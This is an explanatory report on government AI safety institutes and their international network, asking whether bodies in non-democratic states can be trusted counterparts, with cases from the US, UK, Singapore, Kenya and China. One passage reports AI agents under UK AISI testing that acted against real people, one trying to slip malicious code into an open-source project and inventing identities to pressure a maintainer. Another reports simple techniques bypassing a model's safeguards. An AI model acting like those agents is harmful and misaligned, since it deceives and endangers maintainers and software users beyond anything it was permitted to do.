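# AI safety institutes outside democracies, and how international networks choose their counterparts

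## What AI safety institutes do and how their network came about

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, helps write standards for them and works with similar bodies abroad. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Nine countries and the European Union now work together through a network of such bodies. China, the main producer of advanced AI models besides the United States, is not a member, but in February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

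Official names vary, and some have changed more than once. The British body began as the AI Safety Institute and has been the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it. The newest name appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but this report uses CAISI for both. NIST describes the center's job in almost the same way under both names, as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, except that the newer description replaces "AI" with "SI". In a democracy too, an institute's agenda can follow its government's politics. Wählisch (2026), in *What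 Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, sees the 2025 US change as more than a new name because the revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a narrow mandate, the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. All three worked on research, standards and cooperation, and used evaluations throughout this work. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The institutes care most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

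UK AISI's early evaluations, for example, tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on its own in ways that are hard to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers often loosen those safeguards and give the model tools and internet access, which makes the testing itself risky. In July 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that UK AISI was testing acted against real people online. In the worst case, according to Wählisch, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. UK AISI disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reworked their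 design, and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Work on standards turns what the testers learn into guidance for others. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means writing down good practice so that others can repeat it, from setting one, which means turning that guidance into rules that companies must often obey. Most institutes only develop standards. NIST has announced, for instance, that CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system, say in making a weapon. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offered to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not seeking to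 mandate anything. The European Union's AI Office is the exception, since it enforces the EU's AI Act while also running evaluations and representing the EU among the institutes.

Cooperation covers dealings with companies, researchers and other governments. It can begin before an institute is formally announced. The German government decided to create its institute on 8 June 2026 and formally announced its establishment on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early August a "nucleus" drawn from two existing agencies was already in contact with counterparts in France and Britain and with the AI Office. Institutes can also share evaluation results. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic let UK AISI evaluate its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the US institute received the results as well. Araujo and colleagues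 see a difficulty in such arrangements, because companies may not want sensitive data about their models to travel freely across several jurisdictions.

None of this gives an institute much power over the companies. Wählisch points out that an institute can find a dangerous ability but cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, and that it depends on the company's goodwill to see the model at all. Araujo and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about access, because the possibility of stricter rules strengthens a government body's position in negotiations.

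Some institutes do little model testing themselves. Japan's announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' evaluations. According to Araujo and colleagues, only UK AISI had published significant work on concrete evaluations as of October 2024. The three functions therefore describe the group as a whole, and a single institute may do one of them well and leave the rest to its partners. Since the existing institutes differ from each other, a body elsewhere could be equivalent without matching them exactly.

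### The Network

The Network originated at a summit in Seoul, where a group of governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. The signatories wanted to speed up the science of AI safety and reach a common international understanding of it. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the statement contained no specific goals or mechanisms and listed only what cooperation "may include": coordinating research, sharing information, developing best practices, and exchanging evaluations or building them jointly.

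Germany and Italy had both signed the statement and looked like future members, but neither got a seat. In September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would take the last place. Countries could also join without a working institute. France, Kenya and Australia had no body called an AI safety institute when they joined, and CSIS took their inclusion as a sign that they would found one later. At its first meeting, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a mission statement on behalf of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which was broad enough to cover every member.

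The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published on the Network's behalf in July, lists the same ten, and there is no public sign of a change since. Germany is the most likely new member. Pralle and colleagues write that its joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its institute is meant to take part. Nothing shows that it has joined yet. India is not a member, although Wählisch lists it as having an institute.

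From the start, the Network served national interests as well as scientific ones. CSIS recommended it to American readers partly as a way to extend US leadership, arguing that the safety practices it shaped would mostly affect US companies. The present US administration describes it in similar terms. NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

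In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. There the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. UK AISI described the change as a refocusing on the science that underpins evaluation. In principle a network devoted to measurement could admit members who disagree about which harms matter, since laboratories can agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about what to test for. So far the network has not used the change to widen its membership.

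The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside another machine-learning conference. The document is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It explains how to define an evaluation's aim, choose suitable benchmarks, and keep results comparable by controlling the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria for scoring them. It also covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities, and practical matters such as logs and debugging. The guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to benchmark tests, so CAISI has considerable influence on the method even though Britain coordinates the Network. The members' next task is to write further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

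The members have published all of these methods, so anyone can read them, including Chinese evaluators. A body outside the Network misses the discussions behind the document and presumably some material that members share only with each other. In a companion piece, the Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure", withholding material such as test data on hacking or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and details of how to break a model's safeguards. A counterpart's trustworthiness matters most for this kind of material.

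### Autocracies, party-states and the word anquan

Whether a state counts as democratic depends partly on who measures it, and three indices are the most widely used. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects ratings from several thousand country experts and sorts states into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its chief executive or its legislature. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair, or citizens lack the freedoms of speech and association needed to make elections meaningful. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects those freedoms. A liberal democracy also has the rule of law and effective checks on the executive by courts and parliament.

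Freedom House, an American non-profit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and rates it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. "Not Free" is its nearest equivalent to "autocracy". The Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research business, scores 60 indicators in five areas (elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, participation, political culture and civil liberties) and averages the area scores on a scale from 0 to 10. It classes states above 8 as full democracies, those above 6 as flawed democracies, those above 4 as hybrid regimes, and the rest as authoritarian.

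All three indices put China in their lowest category, but they disagree about states in the middle. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy in recent years, while Freedom House rates it Partly Free and the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. Singapore, a member of the Network, has received the same three classifications. Differences in method explain some of this disagreement. Under V-Dem's rules, a state whose elections fail the test cannot be a democracy, however well it scores on other measures, whereas in an index that averages scores, a capable administration can make up for weak political competition. If the Network admitted only democracies, some countries' eligibility would therefore depend on which index it used.

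China is also a party-state, meaning that the ruling party directs the state. Some autocracies are not, such as Saudi Arabia, which has no political parties. China's Communist Party keeps committees inside ministries, universities and many companies, and some offices belong to both party and state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI services and is the main online censor, is also the office of a Party commission, under another name. This complicates the definition of an AI safety institute, because it is harder to tell in China than in Britain whether a body is part of the government. A Chinese association or university laboratory may answer to the Party without being formally part of the state, and a body with an official-sounding title may have little authority.

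The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and is used in the terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. A Chinese institution that works on "AI *anquan*" may be studying whether models can help to build weapons, protecting computer systems from hackers, or keeping chatbots within the state's political limits on speech, known as content security. Often it does several of these. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has published guidance on testing what generative AI services produce. Araujo and colleagues list some of the risks it covers, including ethnic discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Under the same guidance, companies should pay attention to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but no specific measures against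 these are required. Translating *anquan* as "safety" throughout would make this work look closer to UK AISI's than it is, while always using "security" would hide the overlap.

Whether an AI safety institute can do its job in a non-democratic state is a separate question from whom outsiders should deal with there. To do its job, an institute must be able to get access to models, test them honestly and report results that the government or a favoured company would rather not hear. An institute might do excellent technical work under an autocracy and still be the wrong recipient for a foreign partner's test data, because of who else would see the data. A state with no institute that fits the definition might still have a university laboratory or standards committee that could usefully compare test methods with colleagues abroad.

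## What an institute needs in order to work, and which of it depends on democracy

Other governments can rely on an institute's results only if the institute meets six conditions. Any government with money and engineers can meet some of them, but the rest depend on whether officials can report bad news without losing their jobs.

| Condition | Signs that it is present | Does it depend on democracy? |
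|---|---|---|
| Technical skill and computing power | Published evaluations that outsiders can repeat; experienced testers; a budget for running large models | No |
| Access to models before release | Results dated before a launch; tests with the safeguards switched off | No. A state can compel access, or companies can grant it |
| Independence from developers | Public funding; declared interests; findings that hurt a domestic company | Partly. Rules can separate the two, but courts and the press help to expose breaches |
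| Freedom from political direction of results | A director whom ministers cannot easily remove; no political approval of reports | Largely, on courts, a legislature and the press more than on elections |
| Freedom to publish unwelcome findings | A record of having done so | Largely, on a free press and legal protection for those who speak out |
| A route from findings to decisions | A named authority that receives results; a release that changed because of them | No |

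### Signs that an institute can work

Funding is the easiest requirement to check, and a rich autocracy could easily spend more on an institute than the US does. The US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Yet Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the center is supposed to judge systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

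An institute's access to a model limits what it can test, as a joint British and American test in July 2026 shows. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so the developers must have cooperated. The testers ran only a selection of their cyber evaluations on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because of how it was hosted. Its overall cyber score is therefore based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the others.

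The American companies grant this access voluntarily, but a state can also demand it. China requires providers of many public AI services to complete a security assessment and register with the CAC before launch. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Compelling access requires a law and a government willing to enforce it, which democracies and non-democracies can both have.

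Close ties to industry help an institute but also put it at risk. Araujo and colleagues describe the first institutes' relationship with companies as productive but note that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. The risk is greater where one organisation both builds and tests models, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does. Industry and oversight can also overlap in democracies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, describes an American plan under which the director of national intelligence may let leading developers set up their own organisation for safety and security standards.

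It is harder for outsiders to judge whether an institute is free to publish what it likes, because some results ought to stay secret. Asia Society reports that the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of suppression. A pattern is better evidence, such as an institute regularly finding fault with foreign models but never with domestic ones.

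Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. One US agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards, whereas most AI safety institutes can only advise. This condition is the only one that an authoritarian government may find easier to meet, since it can order a company to delay a release without waiting for a court or a legislature.

### The case for and against democracy as a precondition

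In a well-known argument for democracy, the economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers who face elections have a reason to prevent a disaster, and they and the public learn from a free press that one is coming. Applied to AI testing, the argument is mainly about withheld results. An institute's report that it found no dangerous abilities in a new model is informative only if the institute would have disclosed any it had found. Where testers can lose their careers or go to prison for disclosing a bad result, outsiders cannot tell a safe model from a suppressed finding. Outside scrutiny and protection for people who report bad news make a clean result believable. On this view, technical skill cannot make up for their absence, because the partner abroad never sees the results that testers had to withhold.

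However, measurement is technical. Whether a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network does not depend on the politics of the country where it is tested. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run the model, so a foreign laboratory can repeat the test. An authoritarian state can also compel access that a democracy has to request. And it has its own reasons to want honest results, because a model that helps people build biological weapons or attack power grids threatens the rulers as well as the public.

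The two arguments are partly about different things. The second is convincing about how well an institute can test, and about results that others can check. It is much weaker on tests of unreleased models, which nobody abroad can repeat and for which a partner most needs to trust the institute's word. It also assumes that the people who run the tests will share the rulers' wish to know, but officials further down may have more to fear from bad news than their superiors do.

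### Chinese aviation and two epidemics

Civil aviation is the best example of an authoritarian state building a safety system that foreigners trust. Chinese airlines had a dismal record in the early 1990s. A China Southern flight crashed near Guilin in November 1992, killing all 141 people on board, and a China Northwest flight broke up near Xi'an in June 1994, killing 160. Two more crashes in spring 2002 killed 241 people. But after a crash at Yichun killed 44 in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew for more than eleven years and over 100 million hours without a fatal crash, until a China Eastern Boeing 737 came down in March 2022 with 132 people on board.

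Foreign help contributed to the improvement in Chinese aviation safety. *China Airborne* (Fallows 2012) describes how American regulators and Boeing worked with their Chinese counterparts on training, procedures and inspection. China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration, based many of its rules on the American ones, and the two governments signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005. The Americans also had leverage, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from cooperation, because Chinese airlines were replacing Soviet-built aircraft with newer Western ones at the same time, and flying became safer almost everywhere.

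China's aviation regulator has sometimes acted faster than the American one. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, raising the death toll from the two accidents to 346, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, waited until 13 March. But the details of the American failure became public because a House of Representatives committee investigated it and published its findings in 2020. China has been less open about its worst recent accident, a crash in 2022. American investigators helped read the flight recorders, but three years later the Chinese regulator had still not published a final report on the cause.

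Early in an epidemic, the bad news is still uncertain and only a few people have it, so secrecy can delay the response. Yanzhong Huang (2004), in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China*, attributes China's slow response in 2003 to SARS, which killed 774 people worldwide, to secrecy rules as well as political caution. Experts in Guangdong province had investigated the new disease by late January, but they marked their report "top secret", and for three days no official authorized to open it was available. Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke about it risked prosecution. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told foreign media that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the ministry admitted. Later that month the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing,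 and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

China responded by building an electronic system through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to Beijing, but the system did not prevent a similar failure in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat about a SARS-like illness, and on 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. They did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. The laboratories worked quickly and competently throughout, but they did not have permission to publish.

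Suppression also occurred in democracies during the same pandemic. In 2020, political appointees in the US health department pressed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to change its weekly scientific reports. Journalists revealed this within months, and a congressional committee later published emails documenting the pressure. Outside scrutiny did not prevent the interference, but it left a record that other countries could consider when reading the agency's work.

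These cases partly support both arguments. Aviation shows that competent technical regulation does not need elections or a free press, at least when foreigners can inspect the system and punish failure. A crash is also very hard to hide, and an airline whose planes crash loses passengers. A worrying evaluation result is more like the first cases of an unknown pneumonia, because few people know of it, its meaning is open to dispute, and an official who raises the alarm may turn out to be wrong. I expect an AI institute's early warnings to resemble those first cases more often than a plane crash.

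The comparison has limits. It rests on a few cases from one country, chosen because they are well known, and AI has no accident rate that would show whether an institute is working. Local officials in Wuhan hid bad news from their superiors as well as from the public, whereas a national AI institute would report directly to the central government. Aviation regulators can also act on what they find, which most AI safety institutes cannot do.

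### Political pressure on the American institute

The United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, but its institute, CAISI, has still come under political pressure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked there. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding.

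Burns's removal looks more like political direction than the application of a conflict-of-interest rule. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, which is a legitimate reason to keep a developer's former employee out of the job. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns had worked at OpenAI too, and none of the accounts gives that as a reason for his removal.

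His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to a Commerce Department spokesperson (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

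In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The *Wall Street Journal* published the original story on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. According to the report, the officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

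ABC News overstated the case when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later. A report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed on 17 September. CAISI has also issued guidance on evaluation and on responding to incidents.

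All three assessments since June are of Chinese models, but the pattern began before the pause. The model evaluations that NIST lists for the center from the year before June are of systems by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last listed evaluation devoted to an American model dates from late 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. Some of this has an innocent explanation, because anyone may test a model whose weights are public, while American companies share unreleased models under voluntary agreements and may expect discretion. The center's mandate also directs it towards foreign rivals, since NIST lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and the state of international competition.

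Selective publication does not make the published results wrong. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports separate tests at Anthropic that also found strong cyber abilities in GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but the weights are public, so others can check the results. A foreign institute can therefore use CAISI's reports on Chinese models with some confidence, but the absence of similar reports on American models is not evidence that those models are safe.

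The power to act on results has moved to other agencies. The June order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Asia Society calls the result an expertise-authority gap, because CAISI knows how to test models but cannot control their release, while the agencies with more authority are not set up to test them.

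Outside scrutiny partly worked. The press revealed the pause, and within three weeks a Republican senator had publicly objected. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help American researchers and companies (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Congress began asking questions in August, but by early December the public reports on American models had not resumed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees from repercussions, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

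This was very different from Wuhan in 2020, because nobody had to sign a confession and the interference became public while it was happening. A foreign partner would know that evidence was missing, but still wouldn't have it.

### The British institute

UK AISI does better on most of the checklist. It has far more money, and it publishes evaluations of leading American models by name. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to two such evaluations from the spring of 2026, on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI also disclosed the accident during its own tests in July.

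Part of this may be luck, because the companies the institute reports on are mostly American and a damaging finding hurts British ministers less than it would hurt the White House. The institute's frankness about a leading British company is largely untested. A developer that disliked a report could also give the institute less access to its next model.

The law also gives UK AISI little protection. Ministers created it inside a government department without an act of Parliament, and a later minister could change its priorities in the same way, as its change of name in 2025 suggests. A partner therefore relies on the institute's record and the current government's restraint, and should reassess both when either changes.

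## Institutes in states that are only partly democratic

The Network has always included countries whose status as democracies is disputed. Two of its ten members, Singapore and Kenya, fall short of democracy on at least one of the main indices. Singapore has run much of the members' joint testing, and its record is the best available evidence on whether an institute can do useful work where political freedom is limited.

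### How the indices rate the ten members

The table shows how the three indices classify the members in their current editions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives V-Dem's classes for the end of 2025 and marks the countries that might belong in a neighbouring class. The scores out of 100 come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, and the last column follows *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU).

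| Member | V-Dem | Freedom House | EIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Liberal democracy | Free (94) | Full democracy |
| Canada | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free (97) | Full democracy |
| European Union | Not rated as a bloc | Not rated as a bloc | Not rated as a bloc |
| France | Liberal democracy, possibly electoral | Free (89) | Full democracy |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | Free (96) | Full democracy |
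| Kenya | Electoral democracy, possibly an autocracy | Partly Free (49) | Hybrid regime |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free (48) | Flawed democracy |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Free (83) | Flawed democracy |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free (92) | Full democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal | Free (81) | Flawed democracy |

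A rule that admitted only democracies would give different results depending on the index used. Under V-Dem's classification, Singapore would have to leave and Kenya could stay, while the EIU's would reverse the outcome. Freedom House scores the two countries one point apart.

A stricter rule would exclude more members. If the Network required liberal democracy in V-Dem's sense, only Australia, France, Japan and South Korea would clearly or probably qualify among the nine states. The rule would exclude Britain, which coordinates the Network, and the United States, which according to Nord and colleagues lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. The EU's seat would also be a problem, because V-Dem classed one EU member state, Hungary, as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025.

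### Singapore's institute

Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its AI safety institute. The designation came on 22 May 2024, the day after governments released the Seoul Statement, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the centre leads the technical work in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA develops the policy and deals with institutes abroad. A foreign partner therefore negotiates with IMDA, while much of the testing expertise is at a university.

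IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* puts the centre's funding at S$50 million, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant started in October 2022, well over a year before the centre became a safety institute. It also has to cover research on privacy technology, the training of 100 researchers and a "sandbox" in which businesses can try out ways of sharing data. It is therefore not a budget for testing frontier models, and is not comparable with the American institute's budget.

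### The joint testing exercises

The members first tested a model together in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore then led a larger exercise to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. All ten members except the United States took part, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

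The participants tested two open-weight models in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both another AI model and human reviewers judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that relies on automatic scoring could therefore misjudge a model in a language its staff do not speak.

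This work has influenced what the Network recommends. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed the points on which members agreed, including that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and UK AISI led the part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the method for Singapore's part. The team adapted English test material, had people and machines translate it into eight other languages, and had native speakers check the translations. Singapore ran the tests on its own open-source tool, Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), and sent the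 other participants guides for reviewing the output. Two AI judges scored each test, because the single judge used earlier had given too little to compare against. Each participant then analysed the results in its own language, and Singapore led the overall analysis.

The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models, so the exercise is weak evidence of which agents are safe. It is more informative about Singapore's standing, because eight other members, most of them established democracies, let a state that V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy run the tests and lead the analysis. They did not have to rely on Singapore for everything, since France and South Korea ran their own variations and native speakers elsewhere read the agents' output. The tasks came from public benchmarks, so Singapore did not need anyone's secret test data. The arrangement is good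 evidence that members trust Singapore's competence, but it doesn't show that they would trust it with material on biological weapons.

Singapore has also worked with members one at a time. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's to study whether AI judges score consistently across languages. It worked with South Korea's to follow up a problem from the third exercise, in which agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. The institutes looked for five kinds of leak, such as when an agent fails to recognise a password as sensitive or sends internal information to the wrong audience. Most earlier research had dealt with attackers who trick an agent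 into giving data away.

In July 2026 the institute published a paper on how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, a question that the members had left open in February. The distinction matters because customers rarely use a bare model. A bank's chatbot combines a model with the bank's instructions, documents, filters and customer database, and a model that behaves well by itself may still reveal an account balance once it can search that database. According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, evaluators should identify the risks of the particular system, build a realistic test environment and representative data, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. They should score with a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers.

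This is respectable work, and much of it fills a gap that the British and American institutes had left. Singapore clearly has the technical skill an institute needs. The exercises are weaker evidence on whether it meets the political conditions, because none of them required the institute to publish something its own government would have wanted to keep quiet.

### Singapore's law on online falsehoods

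The first reason for caution is Singapore's political system, which the People's Action Party has dominated since 1959. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) describes a legal framework that allows some pluralism but constrains opposition parties and limits free expression.

The law closest to the institute's field is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since 2 October 2019. Its stated purposes include preventing the spread of false statements of fact and suppressing support for it (Singapore Statutes Online, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, 2019). A minister can act when someone has made a false statement online and action is in the public interest. The main tool is a correction direction, which leaves the statement online. In more serious cases, the government can order someone to stop communicating a statement or have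 access to it disabled (POFMA Office, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*). A recipient can appeal to the High Court, but only after asking the minister to change the order. The first order, in November 2019, concerned a Facebook post in which opposition politician Brad Bowyer questioned the independence of state investment companies.

The office that enforces this law is part of IMDA, the agency responsible for the AI safety institute. The POFMA Office's *About Us* page states that it issues directions on ministers' instructions. *New office to be set up to tackle fake news* (Ang, 2019) reports that S Iswaran, the minister responsible, said IMDA was chosen for its experience with broadcasting law and other content rules. China's CAC also combines AI policy with control of online speech. Singapore's approach is much milder, since its main tool for controlling speech is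 adding a correction, and it has relied largely on voluntary guidance for AI companies. Still, a partner that objects in principle to working with a body housed in the same agency as a content regulator would have to object to Singapore too.

It is harder to say whether the law has affected the institute's work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute does not mention POFMA when it describes its activities. Its joint tests covered crime, privacy, fraud and data leaks, and Singaporean ministers and Canadian testers probably agree on what counts as a bad answer in those areas. The law and the institute's work are most likely to overlap in "content assurance", which NTU Singapore lists among the institute's initial areas of interest. The term usually refers to ways of showing where a picture or text came from and whether AI produced it. Singapore set up a separate body, the Centre for Advanced Technologies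 in Online Safety, to develop tools against deepfakes and online falsehoods.

A less visible effect is that researchers might avoid some subjects without anyone telling them to. For example, to test whether chatbots repeat false claims about Singaporean politics, the institute would need a list of correct answers, and ministers have the legal power to declare a statement false. Avoiding such subjects would matter a good deal to a partner that wanted a joint study of AI and elections, but hardly at all to one that wanted to know how well safeguards work in Malay.

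### Kenya

Kenya is the Network's only African member and had no AI safety institute when it joined. The report on the multilingual exercise lists Kenya by country, without naming a specific body. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, has represented Kenya in international talks on AI, but his diplomatic role does not give the country the capacity to test AI systems.

Kenya's clearest contribution is language expertise. It took part in both exercises that the United States missed, and the multilingual report has a chapter on Kiswahili, which tens of millions of people in East Africa speak. Native speakers can notice when a translated prompt sounds wrong or a refusal makes no sense, and a larger institute in London or Singapore may have nobody who can do this.

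Kenya's political standing has meanwhile weakened. Freedom House lowered the country's score in its latest edition. Semafor's *Global web freedoms tumble* (2025) reports that Kenya's conditions deteriorated the most among the 72 countries in Freedom House's separate study of the internet, after a seven-hour shutdown during anti-corruption protests. EIU describes further protests after an activist blogger died in police custody in June 2025. These developments do not make Kenyan reviewers less able to judge whether a Kiswahili answer explains how to commit fraud. At present, Kenya's technical capacity limits it as a counterpart more than its politics do.

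### India

India was not on the Network's list in July 2026, though it seems a more obvious member than Kenya. It has a large software industry and more than a billion potential users of AI, and its government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025.

India's democratic record does not explain its absence from the Network, which accepted Singapore. All three indices put the two countries in the same class, and Freedom House gives India 62 points, 14 more than Singapore. EIU gives India 6.96 out of 10, a score that fell during 2025 amid concerns over electoral violence and uneven law enforcement.

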